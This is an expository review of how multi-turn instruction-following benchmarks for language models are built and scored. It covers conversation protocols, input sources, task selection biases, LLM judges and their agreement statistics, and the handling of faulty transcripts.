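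Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the simulated users are too passive. When the model makes a wrong assumption, these users add the next detail without correcting it, and the model may take this for approval. Liu and colleagues also defend early answers as a rational result of training, which rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies. Under this view, the problem is mainly how models interpret users, and larger models would not solve it because the necessary information is missing.

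That argument is sound for the early turns but weaker for the last one. By then the user has supplied every piece, and the bulleted list shows that the pieces are sufficient. Liu and colleagues also describe the loss as a nearly constant 60% across models, but in the original results models keep about 60% of their score.

Their remedy is a second language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction and passes only that to the assistant. They report that this recovers much of the loss in models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. The rewriting model follows guidelines drawn from failed conversations in the same benchmark, so it may work better with the simulated user than with real people.

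Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations are not natural, but expect real ones to go worse because real users may never supply some details. But real users may object to a wrong answer, which would help the model. Neither team tested real users, so the size of the loss in everyday use is unknown.

Training can reduce the performance lost when a request arrives in pieces. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports drops of up to 65% and trains models to keep a short running summary of the conversation. These models did better than models trained on the full history, even when the summary-trained models could see the full history during the test. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a model both for correct answers and for abstaining.

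### When earlier replies contradict the instruction

Language models learn to continue patterns before they learn to follow instructions, so a series of similar replies can compete with an explicit rule. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) calls this instruction-induction conflict. In its experiment, the user first asks for a certain kind of reply to every question. The conversation then continues with 1 to 50 prewritten replies that all do something else, and the user never objects. Finally, the model answers a new question itself.

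Some instructions require a fixed phrase. For example, the user asks for "USA" every time, but all the prewritten replies are "EU". Others require varied replies, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies are in French. The researchers tested 13 models at twelve conversation lengths. The table shows average compliance over all lengths and the switching point, which is the smallest number of contrary replies at which compliance was 50% or less.

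| Model | Fixed phrase: compliance | Fixed phrase: switching point | Varied replies: compliance | Varied replies: switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | None up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Average of 13 models | 27% | | 43% | |

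Size does not explain these differences, since Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 has 235 billion. For some models, compliance depended heavily on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to state something true or to say "I love being helpful" 87% of the time, but the opposite instructions only 6%.

Reasoning before answering helped both models tested with and without it. GPT-5.2's compliance rose to 64% with fixed phrases and 92% with varied replies. Hermes 4 70B's rose from 2% to 68% with fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% with varied replies. In one case, Hermes worked out that it should answer "USA" but answered "EU". In another, it noticed that all the earlier translations were in French and concluded that the user had asked for Russian by mistake.

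That conclusion is plausible, since a user who has accepted 43 French translations without complaint may well want French. As with Jay's snowballs, the model has to interpret the user's silence. Camassa and Shiller also told six models that the earlier replies were prewritten, and five complied more often. But the same message told the models to take care to follow the instruction, so that reminder may have helped as much as the explanation.

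Models may resist the pattern better when the replies vary, because they have no single phrase to copy. In a follow-up with three models, compliance averaged 57% to 69% when the replies were random facts on a fixed topic and 43% when they were one-word labels for the user's question. This suggests that varied wording helps more than attention to the question. Llama 3.3 showed the reverse, with 93% compliance for the labels and 51% to 73% for the random facts. Even one example may influence a model. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) places a single sentence between a rule that redefines a word and the test, and finds that behaviour depends on how the sentence relates to the rule.

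### Fixed-context and live protocols

Earlier replies can steer later ones, so a test's results depend on who writes the earlier replies. Camassa and Shiller, like Audio MultiChallenge and ComplexIF, use a fixed-context protocol, which gives every model the same conversation up to the reply being tested. In Ruth's case, the test's builder would write her three messages and the first two replies, and each model would write only the third reply.

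Laban and colleagues use a live protocol, as *SEQUOR* does:

1. The model receives Ruth's first message and writes a list.
2. The software adds her second message below that list, and the model replies again.
3. The third message follows the model's own two replies, including any mistakes in them.

The fixed-context protocol makes models easier to compare because they all answer the same input. In a live conversation, a model that left the removal van out of its first list may leave it out of the third too. A live test would therefore reflect what Ruth would experience, but its final score would not show whether the third request was difficult in itself.

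A live protocol also needs user messages that fit replies nobody has seen in advance. Suppose Ruth's scripted second message is "Merge bullets three and four, they're both about the van." If the model mentioned the van only in bullet two, the message makes no sense. *SEQUOR* avoids this by asking questions that do not depend on earlier answers. A simulated user can adapt to what the model wrote, but then each model has a different conversation, and the simulator can make mistakes. Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of their conversations and judged about 98% of them valid.

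Prewritten replies can make a test easier. If the second reply already has six bullets with dates such as "13 May", a model can copy the format without checking Ruth's rules. Similarly, models in the VerIFY experiments complied more often after replies that followed the instructions. A fixed-context score can therefore overstate how well a weak model would do after its own replies, and prewritten mistakes could make a good model look worse than it is.

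### Three tasks in short and extended form

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) also uses prewritten conversations, but compares each with a single-turn version of the task. It has three tasks, each scored pass or fail: keeping to a five-sentence limit, choosing the right tool for a request, and extracting the date, time and party size of a restaurant booking. GPT-5 wrote about 100 conversations for each task and condition. In the multi-turn versions, the limit comes at the start, requests for different tools alternate, and the person booking changes their mind or talks about other things.

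| Task | Nine models: single / extended | GPT-4o: single / extended | Gemini 2.5 Flash: single / extended | Qwen3 32B: single / extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sentence limit | 76.4% / 39.6% | 96% / 63% | 96% / 89% | 92% / 54% |
| Choice of tool | 99.9% / 76.3% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 47% |
| Restaurant booking | 98.1% / 92.4% | 100% / 86% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 89% |

Compliance with the sentence limit fell most. The final question invites a long answer, such as an account of the rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire, as does the question in the single-turn version, so the question alone does not explain the drop. The design does not show whether models lost track of the limit or followed the example of GPT-5's replies.

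The number of relevant tools mattered more than the length of the conversation. Accuracy fell from 98% with two tools to 64% with five, but did not decline steadily as conversations grew from 6 to 16 turns. Myung concludes that length is not the main cause of failures on the sentence limit either. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because the breakdown covers only six conversation lengths, with pass rates between 15% and 40%. The 96% that Myung cites for ten turns comes from the tool task.

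Accuracy held up best on bookings, perhaps because the answer consists of three short, explicit values. Models got all three right 85% of the time when the user had changed their mind and 91% when the user had mentioned other people's bookings. Some of the remaining errors could be in the answer key, which Myung checked only in part. In one published example, the user wants a table at 7 pm and mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, and the answer listed as correct is 6 pm, though the columns for the model's answer and the correct answer may be swapped.

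## How realistic test sets are built

Builders of realistic benchmarks must decide where the inputs come from, how noise gets into them and which candidate tasks to keep. These decisions can change a model's score as much as a real difference in ability does. Myung, for example, had GPT-5 write the test conversations, which is quick, but real users may not talk that way.

### Where the inputs come from

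Designers have four main sources. Contamination in the table means that a model has already seen the test material in training.

| Source | Realism | Privacy | Price | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of real use | Highest | Personal details must go, and many logs must stay private | Cheap to collect, costly to clean and label | Likely for public logs |
| People writing to a brief | Good, but the writers know it is a test | Few problems | Highest, often hours per task | Unlikely until publication |
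| Simulated users | Lowest | Few problems | Lowest | Unlikely, since each conversation is new |
| Natural records, such as sports commentary | Real source text, invented requests | Few problems with public records | Low if programs can extract the answers | Likely for public records |

Logs of real conversations make poor test items, according to Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) in *Hy-MultiTurn*, because several things often go wrong at once and nobody can rerun the conversation under controlled conditions to find the cause. The team therefore masked personal details in failed conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, sorted the failures into six types, and then wrote 209 new Chinese tasks that contain no text from real users. In one task, the user complains about cat hair in turn 2 and asks in turn 45 for ten flowers for the home, such as lilies, which are poisonous to cats.

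The team also checked how many real failures the six types cover. It used a language model to help label 1,875 other conversations drawn from a pool of likely problem cases. Of the 1,354 with a substantive problem, 47.5% fitted one of the six types. Most of the others involved problems such as invented facts, failed tools or cut-off replies. *SEQUOR* stays closer to its logs in one respect, because it keeps the users' own constraints and invents only the conversations around them.

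Logged conversations also don't work in a live test, because a recorded "yes" or "that one" may not fit a new model's question, as *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out. Simulated users avoid this problem but may be easier to work with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little frustration or vagueness, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

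The direction of this error can vary with task difficulty. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult retail tasks in τ-bench, but worse on hard ones. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A designer therefore cannot correct for simulated users by subtracting a fixed number of points.

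### Sports commentary in MARS-Bench

Test builders can use existing records instead of inventing a long source text. *MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses live text commentary on 120 basketball and ice hockey games from the sports site ESPN and the Chinese fan site Hupu. The model receives each game in instalments, over about 33 turns, and writes every reply itself. It has to give the score, find events in a given period, work out when the lead changed, or use a format that depends on the turn. The records list every event with its time, so a program can extract the correct answers. People and a language model then review them.

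Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 72.4, and DeepSeek-R1 was the best open model, at 45.4. On the instruction-following tasks, Gemini scored 65.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.0. The commentary is real, but the requests are less natural, and some are unrelated mathematics problems that test whether the model can switch tasks. Models may also have trained on reports of the same games, although that would help them more with recalling a game's final score than with following a format rule.

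Yang and colleagues also presented the same records either in one message or over 20 turns. Most models did worse with 20 turns, while Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about the same. This suggests that splitting a text into turns can hurt performance even when the words stay the same. They attribute the drop to the markers between turns absorbing the model's attention, but they looked for this effect in only one small model.

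### Expert writers: CL-bench and Innodata

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn new rules or facts from long supplied material and apply them. Experts wrote 500 source texts, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000. About half of the tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. Each source text and its tasks took about 20 hours of work, or roughly 10,000 hours for the whole set.

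The experts avoided contamination by inventing material, altering real material, or using very new or obscure material. To check this, the researchers removed the source texts, and a model then solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. In one task, the user wants a drone to deliver dangerous goods and asks for a command that isn't in the drone's manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the required airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination.

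GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the tasks, while the ten models averaged 17.2%. Scores are low partly because an answer must meet every rubric item, and a task has 16.6 items on average. A model that met each item 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. Still, more than half of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring something in the source text, and 35% involved a format error.

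*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve ways of organising the material, including better retrieval and self-checking, and found limited gains over giving the model the full text. Training works better. In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 4,179 new examples that follow CL-bench's four categories but reuse none of its texts or questions, and the models' scores rose. New test material therefore keeps a model from remembering the answers, but developers can still train for the kind of task, as they did with IFEval.

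In *Long Context LLM Benchmark for Complex AI Interactions*, Cisar and Steuck (2026) report preliminary results from Innodata, a company that sells data and evaluation services. Experts write conversations with attached documents or images, following a brief that sets the prompt length, task type and kind of attachment. Software then generates the rubric, two language models judge each answer, and a third settles disagreements. The first ranking covers Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 mini. Each passed more than half of the cases with up to 50,000 words of material, but GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate fell quickly as the material approached 100,000 words.

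These results are weaker evidence than a full paper because the company has a commercial interest and expects the ranking to change. Its pass mark is also lenient. An answer passes if it meets 90% of its rubric items. A typical case has 21 to 31 items, so an answer can pass while missing two or three, which could include the rule that mattered most to the user.

### Collected and injected noise

Designers can collect noise that arose naturally or add it to clean material. For Audio MultiChallenge, Gosai and colleagues recorded unscripted speech, so the hesitations and corrections come where speakers make them. *MultiOCR-QA* likewise uses real scanning errors. However, designers cannot control the amount of natural noise, and to measure its effect they need a carefully corrected version of every text.

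OHRBench and ENDow instead injected noise in several strengths. The same task then exists in clean and damaged versions, and the difference in score measures the effect of the damage. But a simple program tends to spread errors evenly, while real errors cluster. A speech recogniser may get the same unusual name wrong throughout a meeting, and a crease can damage a whole row of a table. Random changes to letters also rarely produce a plausible wrong date, such as "the thirtieth" for "the thirteenth". Synthetic speech lacks many natural hesitations.

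Adding irrelevant conversation can also invalidate a task. Ye and colleagues fixed each task's correct answer and scoring first, then inserted from five to more than 40 irrelevant turns. They rejected any turn that would change or reveal the answer. For example, if an answer depends on the user being in seventh grade, no inserted turn may suggest that the user is an adult.

This keeps the scoring sound but excludes borderline remarks, which are common in real meetings and hard to fit into a test that requires one fixed answer. If someone in Ruth's meeting says "we might not even need the van", the remark doesn't cancel the booking but is still relevant to it, and a careful list might mark the booking as uncertain.

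### Who writes the earlier replies

Ye and colleagues also compared three versions of the conversation history for 17 models. In the first, each model wrote its own earlier replies. In the second, GPT-5.5 wrote them, and the third included only the user's messages. The table shows the average share of rubric items met, weighted by importance.

| Task | Model's own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User's messages only |
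|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact mentioned in passing | 44.3% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Track values that keep changing | 61.3% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Withhold an action until its conditions are met | 56.5% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

When values kept changing, deleting the models' own replies helped as much as replacing them with GPT-5.5's, so those replies must have caused most of the loss, probably by repeating outdated values. Laban and colleagues could not separate this effect from that of the user's piecemeal messages. When facts were mentioned in passing, GPT-5.5's replies helped because they restated the fact, for example by suggesting pet-safe flowers. The experiment used one run and one judge, but the 14-point gap is large.

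### MultiChallenge

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is the text benchmark that Audio MultiChallenge extends. It has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, averaging five turns and about 1,230 words. Every model gets the same conversation history, and an LLM judge uses one rubric item to decide whether the model's last reply passes.

| Category | Conversations | Example |
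|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | The user bans films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, then asks for historical films two turns later |
| Inference memory | 113 | The user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy, then asks for dessert recipes |
| Reliable versioned editing | 41 | After several changes to a schedule, the user returns to the version before the workshop's end time moved |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The model has said to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi, but the user assumes that only choosing a book is left |

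Language models wrote the first drafts. One planned a conversation, another wrote user messages designed to provoke a mistake, and a third, drawn at random from six leading models, generated the replies. If no mistake occurred before the turn limit, the system discarded the conversation. Human editors then made the remaining drafts more natural, changing about a quarter of the text. Editing took 73.6 minutes per conversation, compared with 154.4 for writing one from scratch.

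The editors tested each conversation on six models (o1-preview, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B) and kept it only if at least three failed. At most three models passed each conversation that was kept, so the six models' average score cannot exceed 50% if they repeat those results, however capable they are. Their actual average was about 23%.

As a simplified example, suppose each of the six models passes a random 70% of the candidate conversations, independently of the others, and gets the same results on every run. About 26% of the candidates would then have three or more failures, and the six models would average 45% on these. A seventh model of equal ability that played no part in the selection would still score 70%. In practice, some conversations are hard for every model, so the seventh model's score would also drop, but by less.

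The published scores suggest such a bias. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model outside the six, scored 16.9%, ahead of GPT-4o at 12.9% and Llama 3.1 405B at 16.5%. Much of its lead over GPT-4o comes from versioned editing, which has only 41 conversations, so chance may also have contributed. Either way, the scores are poor evidence that the small model is better than the other two.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge the bias but expect comparisons between later models to be fair, which may be too optimistic. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) selected test items by one model's errors and found that the set could be unfairly hard for other models built on the same base. New versions of the six models may likewise share some of their predecessors' weaknesses.

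### MultiChallenge scores since January 2025

In January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score on Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* benchmark, 41.4% according to human raters. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the leaderboard with 65.7%. The two scores are not directly comparable because on 3 February Scale AI made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge and revised 54 tasks, a fifth of the total. Gupta and Siegel explain in *MultiChallenge Update* (2026) that the new judge agrees better with people and that the revisions removed ambiguous cases. The leaderboard lists none of the six original models, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise comes from these changes.

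Later progress is easier to interpret because the judge and tasks stayed the same. On 23 March, Gupta and Siegel wondered whether about 66% might be a soft ceiling for current methods. In April, Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard showed Muse Spark at 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 69.2%. Their margins of error overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain. The ranking came out before newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

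Versioned editing, the category closest to Ruth's requests, was the hardest in March. Models averaged about 38.5% on it, and the best scored 57.5%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.0% on inference memory.

### AdvancedIF

People wrote both the prompts and the rubrics for the 1,645 tasks in Meta's *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). The tasks cover three settings: a single message with at least six instructions, a conversation in which the model has to use earlier instructions or details, and a system prompt the model has to follow. For the multi-turn tasks, the writers talked to a language model before adding the final request, so the request fits a real exchange. The same person wrote each task's prompt and rubric, and others reviewed the rubric.

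| | Single message | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 402 | 736 | 507 | |
| Rubric items per task | 7.4 | 6.1 | 9.8 | |
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |

These are the shares of tasks on which an answer met every rubric item, with reasoning on. GPT-5 scored lowest on the system-prompt tasks, which also have the most items to meet. If failures were independent and every task had the average number of items, GPT-5 would meet 95.1% of items in the earlier-turns setting, 96.8% in the system-prompt setting and 98.1% in the single-message setting. By this estimate, it had the most trouble per item with material from earlier turns. In August 2026, the top score on Mercor's *AdvancedIF* leaderboard was 86.7%, though Mercor may have used a different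 test setup.

He and colleagues also kept only the prompts on which the model in the conversation got the final reply wrong. They do not name that model, so readers cannot tell which models' scores the selection lowers.

### Keeping only solvable tasks

A task that every model fails may be very hard, but it may also contain contradictory rules or a faulty answer key, so selecting for failure can let in flawed tasks. Some designers therefore keep only tasks that a strong model has solved at least once. ComplexIF, for example, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for this check.

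Such a filter has the opposite bias to MultiChallenge's rule. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks, and 40 of those are the same. Both are equally good, but the selection changes their scores:

| Tasks kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | 60% |
| The 40 that A fails | 0% | 50% |
| The 60 that A solves | 100% | 67% |

A solvability filter therefore favours the model that supplied the solutions, and perhaps closely related models. It also removes valid tasks that current models can't solve, which raises scores and leaves less room to measure later progress. The advantage doesn't always determine the ranking, since Gemini 3.1 Pro led ComplexIF although it supplied no solutions. Designers can reduce the bias by drawing solutions from several unrelated models, or by having people confirm that an unsolved task has a valid answer.

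To build Hy-MultiTurn, Ye and colleagues started with 1,340 candidate tasks and removed those that were ambiguous, too easy, or failed by every model for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. They hid the models' names during selection, which helps avoid favouring one of them. The remaining 209 tasks separate the models well, and GPT-5.5 came first, meeting every requirement in 41.1% of its answers. But the designers chose how many easy and hard tasks to keep, so this score doesn't measure how often GPT-5.5 would fail in long conversations with real users.

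## Scoring the answers

A valid, solvable task still needs a way to decide whether an answer passes. Benchmarks leave this to programs, language models or people.

| Method | What it can decide | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Counts, keywords, layout, exact values | Almost nothing per answer, once someone has written and tested the program | Rejects harmless variations and ignores meaning |
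| LLM judge with rubric items | Tone, persona, whether a recipe respects an allergy | Usually a fraction of a cent per item | Accepts partly met requirements or adds new ones |
| People | Anything they have the time and knowledge to check | Often minutes per item | Overlook details in long texts and disagree on borderline cases |

A verifier scores the same answer the same way every time, so a badly designed one repeats the same errors. Xu and colleagues left four of IFBench's constraint types out of ComplexIF because they conflict with ordinary answers. The verifier for one of them, nested bullet points, fails any answer with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, including any with bold text.

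LLM judges are cheap on short texts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three low-priced language models each gave about 5,000 verdicts on essays, chatbot replies and similar material, for roughly $2 to $20 per model. Human labelling costs far more. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), skilled workers spent about 500 hours labelling 2,458 rubric items, or about 12 minutes per item. The texts were long, and two groups labelled every item separately.

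Those two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items before they settled their differences, so we should not expect any judge to match people perfectly. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of criteria, and a single LLM verdict matched a reviewer's on 89.9%.

### One narrow question

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues tried two ways of judging the answers in MultiChallenge. The judge agreed with human raters 36% of the time when it got the whole conversation and a description of what counts as passing. Agreement rose to 93% when it got only the final answer and a yes/no question written by a person, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts.

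The judge that saw the whole conversation agreed with people on only 36% of the answers. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so its errors were not just random. People passed only about 23% of the answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. For agreement to fall to 36%, the judge must have passed more than half of the answers that people failed.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest as a reason that the leading models of the time got fewer than half of these conversations right, and a model that misses the nut allergy when suggesting a dessert may well miss it when grading one. The narrow question removes this difficulty because a person has already found the relevant detail. It also shortens the input, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

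A narrow question can miss other faults in an answer. For example, an answer that refuses to suggest any dessert would pass a check for nuts. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also had to leave out conversations whose question was too hard for the judges of the time, which limits how difficult the benchmark can be.

Similarly, when an answer has several rubric items, the judge can check them all at once or one per call. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on items that are met and on items that are not, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with one item per call and 70.4% with the whole list. On multi-turn conversations, it scored 83.5% with one item per call and 57.9% with the whole list. Writing out its reasoning before each verdict added about seven points with either method.

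Pan and colleagues' comparison somewhat favours judging one item at a time, because they kept only items on which four judges had disagreed when given the whole list, and more than half of the labels they treat as correct come from judging items singly. Peng and colleagues used human labels and found that judging items singly helped more on longer answers. Putting several items in one call made little difference on research reports of about 7,000 tokens. On records of coding work, which averaged 49,000 tokens, every judge lost accuracy when a call contained four or five items, often by ten points or more.

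The best current judges come close to human accuracy under these conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the research reports, compared with 94.5% for people. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and people 90.5%.

In the remaining errors, the judge often accepts an answer that meets only part of a requirement or demands something the requirement doesn't mention. In one example, an assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key but mentioned the confidential rule behind its refusal. Under the rubric, the judge had to decide whether the assistant had avoided quoting its confidential instructions. It answered yes, on the grounds that the assistant had kept the key secret.

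LLM judges also have trouble with some rules that a program could check. In *RubricEval*, GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of items about the order of things in an answer. ComplexIF therefore uses programs to check about a fifth of its rubric items and LLM judges for the rest.

### Three judges and Cohen's kappa

To find out how much scores depend on the judge, Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b grade the same answers from 14 models. On average, the models passed 68.1% of tasks with Claude as the judge, 64.3% with gpt-oss-120b and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The largest difference between judges' scores for the same model was 8.7 points. But the judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same order.

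Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, but a ranking by one judge is fairly reliable unless the judge favours certain models. Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that gpt-oss-120b favours itself, but their figures suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 may favour itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It scored its own answers 8.3 points higher than the average of the other two judges, and Sonnet's 8.0 points higher, compared with about five points higher across all 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks and their rubric items, so its own answers may simply fit its reading of them.

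Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of rubric items. These include items scored by programs, on which the judges agree automatically. On the remaining items, they agreed 93% to 95% of the time. But about nine in ten of these items pass, so even two judges who said "yes" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement. If two judges agree on a share $p_o$ of items, and pass shares $a$ and $b$ of them, then

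$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad\text{with}\qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two judges grade 100 items as follows:

| | Judge B: met | Judge B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: met | 89 | 3 |
| Judge A: not met | 3 | 5 |

The two judges agree on 94 of the 100 items. Each passes 92, so chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08², or about 0.853, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853), or 0.59. The judges in ComplexIF had kappas of 0.53 to 0.64, which counts as moderate agreement. In the example, at least one judge finds a fault in 11 items, but both find one in only five of those. Many of these disagreements probably cancel out over thousands of items, which would explain why the rankings barely change.

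Kappa depends on how many items pass, so it is risky to compare kappas from different benchmarks. If the same two judges agreed on 94 of 100 items but each passed only half of them, kappa would be 0.88. In Audio MultiChallenge, Gosai and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.87 between their judge, o4-mini, and human graders, with 93% agreement, no higher than in ComplexIF. But the graded answers came from two models that missed roughly a quarter of the rubric items, so less of the agreement could be due to chance. ComplexIF's kappas also measure agreement between judges rather than agreement with people.

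### How judge errors add up

LLM judges can be better at spotting violations than at confirming that an answer complies. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde and colleagues had two leading models write answers that deliberately followed or broke a given constraint. Four candidate judges recognised 98% to 99% of the violations, but only 85% to 91% of the compliant answers. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because deliberate violations are probably more obvious than accidental ones. The researchers also checked only some of the compliant answers by hand, so others may have broken the constraint.

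*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, found a similar bias in ordinary answers. Its judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted but accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. It sometimes rejected correct answers for not being specific enough. MultiChallenge's judge had the opposite bias when it was given the whole conversation.

When an answer has to meet every item, the chance that a judge wrongly rejects it grows with the number of items, as does the chance that the model fails one. If a judge is right on 95% of items and its errors are independent, it will pass a perfect answer with seven items, about the average in ComplexIF, only 70% of the time (0.95⁷).

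| Judge accuracy per item | 1 item | 3 items | 7 items | 17 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 48% | 17% |

The last column corresponds roughly to CL-bench, where a low score could therefore come partly from the judge.

Judge errors also make models look more alike. Suppose one model answers 80% of seven-item tasks perfectly and another 60%, and their other answers each miss exactly one item. A judge with 95% accuracy on each item would pass 70% of the perfect answers and about 4% of the flawed ones. The models would score 57% and 43%, which keeps them in the right order but shrinks the gap from 20 points to 13.

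A judge's errors may not be independent. If they cluster in a few confusing answers, more of the perfect answers will pass than the table shows. A judge with 95% accuracy could pass up to 95% of them.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes only random errors. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes brought most of the benefit, because further votes don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Using different judges could help more, but the evidence conflicts. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at items on which Jev, a fast classifier, was confidently wrong. The language models' verdicts repeated its mistake 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

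The two results may differ because Peng and colleagues counted all errors on yes/no items, while Rao and Callison-Burch selected the most confident errors and used many graded scales. In *SLR-Eval*, the majority of nine LLM verdicts agreed with the two human reviewers only about one point more often than a single verdict did.

### Correct answers from a faulty transcript

When a transcript contains errors, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a correct answer, which was clear in the earlier cases. Suppose a speaker says that a supplier is in Boston, the transcript has "Austin", and the user asks for a summary. The model can copy the error, correct it or flag it.

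The text given to the judge can affect which of these answers passes. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a study of dialogue summaries, uses a judge that compares each sentence of a summary with the transcript and marks specific facts that the transcript doesn't support. This judge would accept "Austin" and reject "Boston". Shapira and colleagues scored summaries of noisy transcripts with a judge that compared them with a reference summary of the conversation. That judge would tend to favor "Boston", even if the model had no way to determine the right city. A summary that describes the city as uncertain could lose points under both methods.

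A fairer rule is to ask what a careful reader could work out from the input:

| Situation | What a good answer does | Possible rubric item |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants an exact quotation | Copies "Austin" | Does the quotation match the transcript word for word? |
| Other lines make it clear that the city is Boston | Corrects it | Does the answer name Boston as the supplier's city? |
| Other lines raise doubts but don't settle the matter | Flags it | Does the answer say that the city is uncertain? |
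| Nothing in the transcript suggests an error | Copies "Austin" | Does the answer name the city given in the transcript? |

In the last case, the speech recogniser made the mistake. Benchmark designers who also want to measure what reaches the user can report a separate score based on what the speaker actually said. The difference between the two scores shows how much the transcription errors lowered the result.

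Some tasks require literal copying, even of obvious errors. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe pages with deliberately misspelled words. They counted any silent correction as an error, since legal and medical records may need the exact text. When the letters inside a word were scrambled, Qwen3.5-4B restored the original word 27% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash never did.

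Rewarding correction everywhere would also encourage models to change words that were right. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct its own transcripts. Without the recording, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the perfect transcripts, for example by changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the recording, it did so in 1% to 3%. The prompts differed too, but the text-only prompt told the model to leave doubtful passages alone, so the wording is unlikely to explain the errors.

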